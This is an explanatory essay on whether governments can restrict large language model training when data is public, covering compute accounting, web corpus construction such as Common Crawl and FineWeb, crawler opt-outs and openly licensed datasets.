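# Can governments restrict the training of large language models when the training data is public?

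## What does it take to train a language model, and what would restricting it mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. To train one, a developer gathers a very large amount of text, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions are good. Most of that text comes from the open web, where any company, university or individual can collect it.

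Governments may want to control who trains these models and how because they fear misuse, want to protect authors and personal data, or are competing with other states. Some already act on these concerns. The European Union imposes duties on developers of models whose training runs exceed a certain size, and the United States controls exports of the chips used for training. But a state usually restricts a technology by controlling something scarce that the technology requires, such as enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and public text is abundant. Whether governments can restrict training therefore depends on what else it requires and what counts as a restriction.

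### From text to weights

Engineers call the numbers inside a model its weights, or parameters. Each one sets the strength of a connection between two simple processing units in a large network, and a mid-sized model has tens of billions of them. Training produces a file of these weights, and anyone who has the file can run and modify the model without the original text or the computers used to train it.

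Developers use almost all the training text in pretraining, the first and largest stage. Software cuts the collected text (the corpus) into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which has learned a lot about language and the world but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions instead of answering. In post-training, developers turn it into a useful assistant by showing it examples of good answers, training it on comparisons between better and worse ones, and setting it practice tasks, such as maths problems, whose answers a program can check.

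Most companies keep the details of how they train their models to themselves, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, publishes nearly everything. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report how long it took to train a model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 days, at first on 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips and then on 1,024. Two short further stages, one on selected maths, code and question-and-answer text and one on long documents, brought the total to about 47 days. Post-training took roughly nine more. They estimate that the whole process cost $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, but note that the schedule mostly reflects a recipe they had already worked out.

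Pretraining takes up more than four-fifths of the main schedule, but that schedule leaves out some preparatory work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental impact of the same family of models, reports that the developers also used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a different machine to generate synthetic text for post-training and sort practice tasks. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most training.) The 56 days of the main schedule come to at most 1.4 million GPU-hours. The chips differ, so the hours are not directly comparable, but the preparatory work was clearly substantial.

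The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a similar shift across the industry. It says that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power used while a model is answering. It describes pretraining as the stage most sensitive to policies on training data and computing power, while data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning depend more on labour costs, platform policies and rules about contracting workers abroad. A government that controlled only the pretraining text would therefore control less of the process than it would have a few years ago.

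### The other inputs, and how to count compute

Besides data, training needs algorithms (the design of the network and of the training procedure), compute (the computing power that runs the procedure) and skilled people, whose importance is easy to underrate. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, contributed a new idea but used about as much data and compute as researchers already had.

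The inputs can also partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm reaches the same ability with less compute, and compute can be used to generate data, such as the synthetic text used to train Olmo 3. Withholding one input may therefore make a model more expensive to train, but not impossible.

Compute has the practical advantage that it reduces to a single number, the total count of arithmetic operations in the training run. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on a pair of numbers. For the standard kind of model a simple rule gives a good estimate:

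C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how each parameter should change takes about four more.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of this size, which Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained entirely on openly available data. The paper's more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7 per cent higher, and it reports about 6 million GPU-hours. That would take nearly 700 years on one chip, or two months without interruption on 4,096 chips,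 the most used at once.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act, accepts the same rule for large "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and P then has to count only those parameters.) It also accepts a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. For Apertus, the reported hours and the Commission's peak speed for an H100 imply that the chips ran at about a third of their peak, which is plausible. A regulator can use the two methods together to check a developer's claim about a model against what the machines could have done.

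Deciding what to count in the total is less straightforward. The Commission asks developers to include compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if they discarded the data, but lets them leave out exploratory research. A whole project can use far more compute than its final training run. For the successor model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports roughly 2 million GPU-hours in logged training segments, compared with 9 million allocated over the life of the project, although the smaller figure omits post-training, testing and some other phases.

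Apertus is a serious model, but far from the largest. The biggest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the expert assessment on the legal blog Inside Privacy. That is about sixteen times the compute used to train Apertus.

### Which inputs can a state get hold of?

Sastry and colleagues compare the inputs on four properties. Detectability is how easily an outsider can tell that someone has the input and is using it. Excludability is how far others can be kept from using it. Quantifiability is how well one can measure it, and supply chain concentration is how few suppliers it comes from. They also rate the output, the trained model, on the same scale.

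| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model (output) | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute scores high on every criterion because it is physical. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and sits in a building that needs permits and a grid connection. Whoever has the chips can unplug them to cut off a user. Chips are mass-produced and their speeds are published, so inspectors can count them. Very few firms can make advanced chips, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines needed to make them.

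Data differs from chips on almost every point, because chips are rival goods and text is non-rival. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Two developers cannot use the same hour of a chip's time, but a thousand can train on the same web page without using it up. Text also costs almost nothing to copy. At roughly four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. If the police seize a developer's chips, the developer has none left, but if they seize its corpus, it can fetch another copy.

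Published ideas are also hard to restrict. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) adds two difficulties specific to data. People can move data in encrypted form or on a drive in a bag, without the buildings that make compute easy to detect. They can also increasingly generate it by having one model write training text for another.

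Data's "medium" rating for excludability probably averages two very different cases. An owner can keep others from using an unpublished dataset, but text already on the web cannot be recalled, so "medium" seems too high for that text. Excludability could change for text not yet published. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, for instance, warns that the supply of good, openly licensed data is shrinking as rights-holders restrict its reuse for AI.

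The table's ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. Several of the people who made them worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate its competitors. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion about this "healthy". Sastry and colleagues also concede that satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether its machines are training a language model or forecasting the weather, which weakens the case for compute. Ansari's survey of controls built into chips, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), makes a sharper criticism, that policies assume compute is controllable without demonstrating that the technical means exist. Still, the order of the first two rows seems right, because web text is very unlikely to become easier to withhold than advanced chips.

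### What a restriction could be

"Restricting training" can mean several different policies. A ban forbids training altogether or above some size. A licensing rule forbids it until a regulator approves; the usual objections are that licensing shields established firms from competition and encourages them to capture the regulator. A reporting duty allows training but requires the developer to inform the government, as President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, did for the largest runs. A condition on data allows training if the data meets certain rules. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest mandatory filtering of dangerous material, disclosure of datasets to an outside evaluator, and identity checks by firms that sell data. A state can also restrict access to the inputs for training, which in practice has mostly meant blocking exports of advanced chips to particular countries.

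Bans, licences, reporting duties and data conditions are instructions, so they work only on developers who choose to obey or whom the state can find and punish. Denying developers inputs such as chips doesn't depend on their obedience, because they cannot train a model without chips, though someone still has to stop smuggling.

A restriction's reach depends heavily on who is training the model. Domestic firms are easy to restrict because their offices, bank accounts and staff are within reach of a court. A restriction affects a foreign firm mainly if the firm wants to sell in the country that issued it, and otherwise only through inputs the firm has to import. Individuals are too numerous to supervise, though few of them could pay for a run like Olmo 3's. A mid-sized company could, and universities and public laboratories also train models, such as Apertus. Sastry and colleagues worry that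 rules about information in particular will hold back law-abiding and domestic developers without deterring law-breakers and foreigners. For public text, that worry seems close to decisive if the purpose is to stop a determined foreign developer, but it has much less force if the purpose is to make domestic firms respect authors' wishes.

Whether a restriction succeeds depends on its goal. The most demanding goal is prevention, meaning the training run never happens. A restriction might instead delay the run by a year or two, or make it more expensive by pushing the developer towards worse chips or a smaller corpus. Or it might only let officials know who is training what in time to act. A reporting duty can therefore succeed completely without preventing any training, and an export control that a smuggler occasionally evades may still have caused the delay its designers wanted.

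These depend on a choice between stopping all training of capable models and limiting training only at the largest scale. Heim and colleagues explain that the second is easier to sustain. Progress in algorithms and chips keeps lowering the cost of any fixed level of ability, so a rule meant to keep that level out of reach becomes less effective every year. But as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the most capable ones will probably still come from a few developers with enormous clusters, whom a government can watch.

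Even this narrower aim has become harder since 2024. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that ability depends increasingly on the compute spent when a model is in use, which rules about training compute do not limit. In his illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length before answering. If that is even roughly right, a state could fully enforce a ceiling on training compute and still restrict models' abilities less than it expected.

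## How hard is it to assemble a web-scale text corpus?

Public web pages are free to read, but a developer needs trillions of tokens from them in a form a model can learn from. For English, other people have already done most of the collecting and cleaning and given away the results. If developers had to do this work themselves and it were hard enough, it would limit who could train a model, and a government could look for ways to make it harder.

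### Two ways to get the pages

One way to assemble a corpus is to crawl the web oneself. A crawler starts from a list of addresses, fetches each page, stores a copy and adds the links it finds there to its list. A student can write one that handles a few thousand pages. With billions of pages, the operator has to keep the crawler from overloading small sites, fetching the same article from several addresses, and following links through an endless series of automatically generated pages. Crawling at that scale takes a lot of money and expertise. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers.

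The other way is to start from Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has crawled the web since 2007 and lets anyone download the results. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from about 40 million hosts (roughly, websites), or 360 TiB of content before compression (a tebibyte, TiB, is about 1.1 terabytes). The crawl ran from 7 to 20 August, at almost 1,800 pages a second. The compressed files with the full code of every page take up about 85 TiB, and a text-only version takes up 5.84 TiB. This was still the newest crawl on the organisation's blog in mid-September.

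Most pages in a new crawl come from addresses that Common Crawl has visited before. Only 0.7 billion of the August pages came from new addresses. *Krutrim LLM* (2024), which describes an Indian model trained on 93 of these crawls, similarly reports that 2 billion of the roughly 3 billion pages in a typical crawl had appeared in earlier ones. Some of those pages will have changed between crawls, but a developer who lost access to the next few crawls would still have most of the archive's content and would mainly miss recent news and some new sites.

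### Turning pages into training text

Developers don't train on the raw archive, because much of it is menus, cookie notices, advertising, spam and repeated text. One of the best-documented cleaning processes produced FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion English tokens that Penedo and colleagues built at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They took much of the process from earlier corpora, but they tested each step before adopting it and published the code along with the text.

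The team first had to extract the text from each page's code. Common Crawl's ready-made text files include too much menu text, so the team ran a separate extraction program on the full pages. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's longer web report on the same project, compares the two methods on a single crawl from 2019. Common Crawl's files gave about 254 billion tokens and the team's extraction about 200 billion, but the larger set was much worse for training. Extraction was also one of the most expensive steps, and the team suggests that groups with less money could reasonably use the ready-made files.

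The team next applied a first round of filters. A blocklist removed adult sites. A small classifier scored how likely each page was to be in English, and the team kept pages that scored at least 0.65. Simple rules then discarded pages with too much repetition or other signs of poor quality. These filters left about 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls.

The team then removed near-duplicates with a method called MinHash. The software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short fingerprints from them. The fingerprints work in such a way that, for any one of them, the chance that two pages match is equal to the pages' similarity *s*, the share of their distinct five-word runs that both contain. The software divides the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight and counts two pages as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group. The chance of that is:

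1 − (1 − s^8)^14

The method flags two pages as duplicates 98.8 per cent of the time when their similarity is 0.85, about 77 per cent of the time at 0.75, and about 5 per cent of the time at 0.5, so it rarely flags pages that merely quote one another.

The team gained little by removing duplicates across all 96 crawls at once. They worked backwards from the newest crawl, which removed up to 90 per cent of the text in the oldest ones. The 4 trillion tokens that remained were hardly better for training than text with all the duplicates left in. A model trained on what was left of a 2013 crawl did worse than one trained on the text removed from it. The team's explanation is that a page which survives for years and shows up in many crawls is often decent, while text that appears only once is more often junk. They removed duplicates within each crawl separately instead, which left 20 trillion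 tokens.

The team then added two more sets of rules. It borrowed some rules from C4, a 2019 corpus that excludes very short pages and any page containing a curly bracket or the dummy text "lorem ipsum". To develop its own rules, the team examined more than fifty statistics, tested 16 candidate rules and kept three. These remove a page if at most 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 per cent of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

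| Step in building FineWeb | Share of tokens removed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction and first filters | not stated | 36 trillion |
| Duplicates within each crawl | about 44% | 20 trillion |
| Rules borrowed from C4 | about 7% | |
| The team's own three rules | about 22% | 15 trillion |

(The 44 per cent follows from the totals. The last two shares come from tests on one crawl, but multiplying them out gives 14.5 trillion, close to the final size.)

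For Olmo 3, the open model discussed in the previous section, Ettinger and colleagues filtered 252.6 billion web documents down to 38.7 billion, or about 15 per cent. Quality rules removed 76 per cent and the English filter only 2.5 per cent. In *Dolma* (2024), an earlier corpus from the same institute, the English filter removed 62 per cent of the web text by size. The order of the steps probably explains the difference. Quality rules written for English also reject most pages in other languages, so a language filter that runs after them has little left to remove. The share that any single step removes is therefore a poor measure of what the web contains, and comparing it between two corpora is risky.

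### What FineWeb cost

Thomas Wolf (2024), in *A note on our FineWeb dataset release*, wrote that Hugging Face had used about 120,000 hours of H100 chip time to prepare the dataset. Those hours went into experiments rather than cleaning the text. To decide whether a filter helped, the team trained small models on text with and without it and compared the models' scores. The figure therefore does not show that a corpus of this kind is beyond most universities.

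The arithmetic in Wolf's post confirms this. About 200 of the test models each took 5 hours on 64 chips, for a total of 64,000 chip-hours. Another 15 each took about two and a half days on the same number of chips, adding 57,600. The test models therefore used 121,600 chip-hours, which is the entire figure, leaving none for processing text.

Penedo and colleagues count over 70 test models and 80,000 hours, while Hugging Face describes 192 models, trained for more than 60,000 hours to compare one crawl with another. These counts may overlap, so adding them could count some work twice. At $2 an hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed for Olmo 3, the 120,000 hours would cost about $240,000, roughly an eleventh of their estimate for training that model.

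The cleaning ran on thousands of ordinary processors at a time. That isn't cheap either, but it takes none of the specialised chips that export controls cover. Nobody has to repeat the experiments. A group that wants to redo the cleaning can run the published code with the settings that worked best, and a group that only wants the text can skip the cleaning too.

### How long it takes to download

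FineWeb takes up 44 TB on disk. That is 44 × 10^12 bytes, or 3.52 × 10^14 bits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, which many offices and some homes have, moves 10^9 bits a second, so the download takes 352,000 seconds, or about four days. (The previous section's rule of four bytes per token would give 60 TB. The published files are presumably compressed.)

| What to download | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
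|---|---|---|
| Text files of the August 2026 crawl | 5.84 TiB | 14 hours |
| FineWeb | 44 TB | 4 days |
| Full pages of the August 2026 crawl | 84.78 TiB | 8.6 days |

Fetching the full pages of 96 crawls this size over the same connection would take more than two years. A team that wants to redo everything from the raw archive has to rent computers near it in Amazon's cloud or pay for a much faster connection. The finished corpus is less than a hundredth the size of the raw archive.

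### How much does skill in filtering matter?

Better filtering can produce a better training set from the same web pages. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades and used it to filter all of FineWeb. This took 6,000 chip-hours, about $12,000 at the same price, and left 1.3 trillion tokens. A test model trained on the filtered text scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, compared with 33 per cent for one trained on ordinary FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 per cent. The test models were small, with under 2 billion parameters, and stricter filtering made them worse at some tests of everyday common sense.

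*DataComp-LM*, a 2024 project, gives researchers a shared pool of 240 trillion mostly unfiltered tokens from Common Crawl so that they can compare their filters. Its own baseline model scored roughly the same on MMLU as models of similar size from the French company Mistral (63 per cent) and Meta (66 per cent), and used 6.6 times less compute than Meta's. A better corpus can therefore partly make up for a lack of chips, and the project published its method for building one.

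*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out, however, that both of these strict filters discard about 90 per cent of the text, which makes the results less suitable for long training runs. A developer who wanted to train on 15 trillion tokens would have to go through the 1.3 trillion educational tokens more than eleven times, whereas pretraining normally makes one pass or a few. In a few small-scale experiments from 2026, the larger models, given enough training, did better on an unfiltered pool than on a filtered one. It is not yet known whether this holds for models of commercial size. If it does, the biggest developers will depend less on knowing how to filter and more on having the compute to learn from messy text.

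Experts don't fully understand what makes web text good. Wolf wrote in April 2024 that crawls from 2022 and 2023 produced worse models because Common Crawl had begun to filter out more adult sites. The team's longer report found no conclusive explanation for why some crawls do better than others. This uncertainty made the test models worth the expense, and it probably gives companies with large research budgets a lasting advantage in quality, but it doesn't let them control who can get a decent corpus.

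### Who is still left out?

Lack of skill stops few people from assembling a good general English corpus, because the instructions, the code and the finished corpus are all public. Individuals can't afford to repeat the experiments, but almost anyone can afford to use the result. Storage isn't much of an obstacle either. The archive itself has also become easier to use. Common Crawl released the first stable version of a download tool in the summer of 2026, and it has put a copy of its April crawl on Hugging Face. As *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* explains, a user can search the index of that crawl's 2.19 billion pages from a laptop and then fetch only the pages of interest.

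Language is a more serious limit. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how a team building a small German-first model filtered one crawl of 2.3 billion documents. The language filter kept 19.2 million, under 1 per cent. Rules applied to whole documents then removed three-quarters of those, and removing duplicates roughly halved the remainder, leaving 1.87 million. The team lacked the resources to calculate the same statistics for the full archive. German has a wealthy public and a large web presence, so speakers of smaller languages must expect to do worse. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, reports that Common Crawl is working on languages that large web datasets often overlook, but better crawling can only find what people have put online.

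National borders make little difference. The Indian and German teams both used Common Crawl, the American archive. The Chinese group OpenBMB filtered FineWeb again and published the result as *Ultra FineWeb*, and the developer of JoyAI-LLM Flash, a 2026 Chinese model, trained it partly on Common Crawl. None of them needed a licence from the US government or a contract with an American company. FineWeb's licence requires little more than attribution.

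The US government could make future crawls much harder to get from abroad by issuing an order to Common Crawl, an American organisation, and to Amazon and Hugging Face, which distribute its archive. But the order couldn't recall the copies that people already have. About two-thirds of the pages in each new crawl are revisits, so foreign developers would feel the loss slowly and would mainly miss text about recent events. That effect on foreign training looks too small to justify the harm to American universities, which also depend on the free archive and might suffer as much as a Chinese company that can afford its own crawler.

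### What the open corpora lack

Common Crawl is a fairly shallow sample of the web. The August crawl averages about 53 pages per host, so it can hold only a small part of a large site. The crawler also cuts off long files. It kept only the first 1 MiB of each until March 2025 and has kept the first 5 MiB since then, which still isn't enough for some documents. Some site owners ask Common Crawl not to crawl their sites, and the next section covers how much text this removes.

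Common Crawl's archive may include more paywalled journalism than one would expect. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that the archive contains millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Common Crawl disputes this, saying *The Atlantic*'s article made "false and misleading claims".

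Cleaning also creates gaps. FineWeb probably contains little computer code, Penedo and colleagues warn, and the rule against curly brackets must be part of the reason, since many programming languages use them constantly. Penedo and colleagues recommend adding code and specialised sources such as Wikipedia, and they think books and transcripts of speech might help too. Ettinger and colleagues combined web pages with academic PDFs and code repositories in Olmo 3's main corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, all of which they have also published.

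Text written by chatbots could also make newer web crawls less useful for training. Hugging Face counted words and phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", and found a steep rise in crawls made after ChatGPT's release. The small test models trained on those crawls did not seem to perform worse, although the team doubts that this result settles the question for much larger models.

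Large companies treat their private corpora as trade secrets, so it is harder to say how these differ from public ones. Even firms that publish their models' weights, such as Meta with Llama 3, have mostly not released the training text. These companies can crawl more deeply than Common Crawl does, and they can add text they have bought or that their users have written.

The models trained on each kind of corpus allow a rough comparison. In tests that Ettinger and colleagues ran before any post-training, Olmo 3 scored 61.9 on maths, while Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 64.7. Qwen's lead was wider on code, at 48.3 to 39.7, but Olmo 3 led by 79.8 to 68.5 on a group of tests that mix general knowledge with reading comprehension. The models also differ in training length and many other ways, so we can't attribute the gaps to data alone, and both are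 far from the 2026 frontier. At least for a mid-sized model, training only on public text seems to weaken performance in particular subjects, above all programming, but it doesn't prevent a developer from building one.

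## Do opt-outs and crawler blocks keep public text out of training?

Web text is easy to collect partly because most site owners let crawlers in. Since chatbots appeared, many owners have asked AI companies not to use their pages, and some have a hosting company block the crawlers. A government could restrict training by giving these refusals legal force, as the European Union has begun to do. If enough owners refused, good training text might then become scarce. Whether this would work depends on how much text the refusals cover and how much worse a model gets without it.

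### A request and a barrier

Site owners usually refuse crawlers with a text file called robots.txt, which they put at a fixed address on the site. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site that each may visit. Two lines are enough to refuse OpenAI's training crawler, one naming GPTBot and the other disallowing the whole site. A compliant crawler fetches this file first and skips whatever the owner has disallowed.

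The robots.txt convention dates from 1994 and cannot stop a crawler whose operator ignores the file. In *terms.txt*, Chowdhury (2026) proposes a stricter replacement and points out that robots.txt gives a server no way to check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot belongs to OpenAI. The format also has no way to specify purposes, so an owner who wants to appear in search results but stay out of training depends on each company using a separate crawler name for each purpose. In 2025 Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, introduced an extra line that lets owners refuse AI training specifically, but crawlers can ignore this line too.

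Cloudflare can also block any AI crawler it recognises, because visitors to its customers' sites go through its servers. Chowdhury says more than 20 per cent of the web is behind Cloudflare. He also reports that the company had announced that, for sites joining from 15 September 2026, it would by default block training crawlers from pages with advertising.

Blocking works only if the server recognises the crawler. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, was using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it has an interest in reporting such behaviour. An internet standards group is developing a way for crawlers to sign their requests cryptographically. That would expose impostors, but site owners would still have to decide whether to block every automated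 visitor that doesn't sign.

### Copies already in the archives

Opt-outs and crawler blocks work only when a crawler visits. Common Crawl respects robots.txt during each crawl (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025, *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*), but a site that began blocking it in 2023 is still in the 2022 archive. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, sampled pages from popular sites in FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of the FineWeb corpus. Of the sampled text collected before 2024, more than 20 per cent came from pages that were blocking Common Crawl by August 2025.

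Developers can choose to honour opt-outs made after a page was crawled. For the Swiss model Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked which sites had opted out and removed their pages from every crawl back to 2013, which removed more text in English than in other languages. Fan and colleagues applied sites' January 2025 crawler rules to all of FineWeb-Edu and lost 8 per cent of its tokens. That is much less than 20 per cent, probably because their count includes the many small sites that never opt out.

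Even this kind of removal misses text that other people have copied. Fan and colleagues looked for long passages that also appear on the *New York Times* website. Before the removal, 0.354 per cent of documents contained such a passage, and afterwards 0.267 per cent did. Many of the remaining matches were articles republished on blogs and other sites that did not block crawlers.

### How many sites opt out?

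OpenAI announced in August 2023 that its crawler would obey robots.txt, and the number of sites refusing AI crawlers rose quickly. Longpre and colleagues (2024), whose audit Chowdhury summarises, examined 14,000 domains that supply three widely used corpora. In April 2023 almost none of the text came from sites that restricted AI crawlers. A year later more than 5 per cent did, and the share was over a quarter among the most actively maintained sites.

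Later measurements vary widely, mainly because they cover different sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied the million most visited websites. For *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl and reached about 3.4 million sites.

| Sites | Date | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Thousand most visited sites | 2025 | 25.2% |
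| Million most visited sites | 2025 | 10.6% |
| News outlets | 2025 | 34.2% |
| German sites on Common Crawl's lists | October 2026 | 0.70% |
| Czech sites on Common Crawl's lists | October 2026 | 3.82% |
| Slovak sites on Common Crawl's lists | October 2026 | 2.94% |
| Random sample of Slovak sites | October 2026 | 4.30% |

(The 2025 figures count sites that disallow GPTBot. Lawenda counts any machine-readable or written refusal of AI training in the files he collected.)

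The two Slovak figures differ because Common Crawl's crawler skips sites that block it, so those sites rarely get onto lists made from its archive. Lawenda tested this with 10,000 domains drawn at random from the Slovak registry. Among reachable sites missing from Common Crawl's list, 2.75 per cent blocked its crawler, compared with 0.35 per cent of those on the list. The list therefore missed about a third of the country's opt-outs. No other registry in the study publishes its domains, so the size of the error elsewhere is unknown.

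Many site owners who opt out of AI training may not know that they have done so. In the late summer of 2026, Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, added a line to its customers' files that refuses AI training. That default accounts for 78 per cent of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 70 per cent on the Slovak one. Across the platforms Lawenda studied, 60 to 95 per cent of a platform's sites refuse when refusal is the default, compared with about 2 per cent at most when owners have to switch it on. A government that wanted more sites to refuse could get more refusals by persuading a few platforms than by informing millions of owners.

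Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4 per cent of news outlets rated highly for factual accuracy disallow GPTBot, compared with 3.7 per cent of those with a low rating. They worry that new corpora will lean towards partisan and unreliable sources. The share of FineWeb text from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46 per cent in 2020 to 0.26 per cent in 2025. But the share of text that an automatic grader scored as educational rose slightly over a similar period, so there is no sign yet that refusals have made the web as a whole worse for training.

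### Do crawlers obey?

The largest developers' crawlers mostly obey robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 studies that found the declared crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl doing so. One, *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, also covers many other bots and found large differences between them. Bots were most likely to obey a request to slow down and least likely to obey a ban on the whole site. To measure obedience to a total ban, the researchers calculated the share of each bot's visits that went to robots.txt itself, since an obedient bot would fetch nothing else. Bots that gather data for search marketing complied best, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers.

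*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), which reviews this research, notes that some of the apparent non-compliance comes from "spoofing", in which one operator's bot uses another's name. Missed violations are harder to measure, because a company that crawls under an undeclared name, or buys text from someone who does, doesn't show up as a violator in these studies. A company may also train on text from a site that disallows its training crawler if its chatbot fetches a page there to answer a user's question and the company later trains on the conversation.

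Many owners put their objections in terms of service, which crawlers don't read. Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted the use of 45 per cent of the C4 corpus, a far larger share than robots.txt covered. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a large collection of captioned images, where 60 per cent of samples from the 50 biggest sources came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. A law that enforced every written objection would remove much more text than one that enforced only robots.txt.

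### What a model loses when developers comply

Fan and colleagues measured how complying with crawler opt-outs affects test scores by training pairs of models that differed only in their data. They trained one model in each pair on FineWeb-Edu as published and the other on a version without sites that disallowed crawlers on a list of eleven AI bots, or crawlers in general. They call the difference in test scores the data compliance gap.

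Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Across ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the unrestricted model averaged 42.5 per cent and the compliant one 42.8. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4 per cent of the text, the average was 42.6.

The compliant model's tiny lead comes from a single test, in which the model has to work out which of two things a sentence refers to. The compliant model scored 57.5 per cent and the unrestricted model 52.2, where guessing would give 50. Without that test, the unrestricted model leads by 0.3 points. The experiment is best read as having detected no difference, and it could not have detected a small one. The models were also too weak for some of the tests. Both scored 32 per cent on the MMLU exam, where guessing gives 25, and about 20 per cent on a common-sense test with five options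 per question, where guessing gives 20.

On more specific tests, though, the compliant model was worse at recalling facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at spotting deliberately falsified claims. Fan and colleagues suggest that medical, scientific and news sites, which often block crawlers, are good sources of training data for both tasks.

Medicine was the only subject in which publishers' text clearly helped. The team took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, adding back pages from sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central. Its score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 per cent on a test of claims about health and science. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens in total, the same pages didn't improve the PubMedQA score.

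Adding back news sites, or maths and science sites, made no consistent difference. But the medical pages came to about 10 billion tokens, compared with roughly 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science, so an effect was much more likely to show up for medicine.

### Training only on openly licensed text

A much stricter policy would allow training only on text whose owners have given permission. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 7.6 terabytes of such text, mostly in English. All of it is either in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. It includes research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and transcripts of over a million videos. The team left out sources such as YouTube Commons because they couldn't be confident that the stated licences came from the real owners.

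Cleaning reduced the collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, or about 460 billion tokens. Computer code made up 4.8 terabytes of the original, and cleaning removed most of it. The open web contributed only 58 gigabytes of usable pages with a suitable licence, drawn from 52 of Common Crawl's archives.

The team used this text to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. To reach those totals, it had to repeat many of the sources, six times for the first model and up to 16 times for the second. The comparison models are similar in size, but their developers trained them on unlicensed text. Kandpal and colleagues report averages over eleven tests, and the last column excludes the two that measure programming.

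| Model | Training tokens | Average, all tests | Average without programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 |
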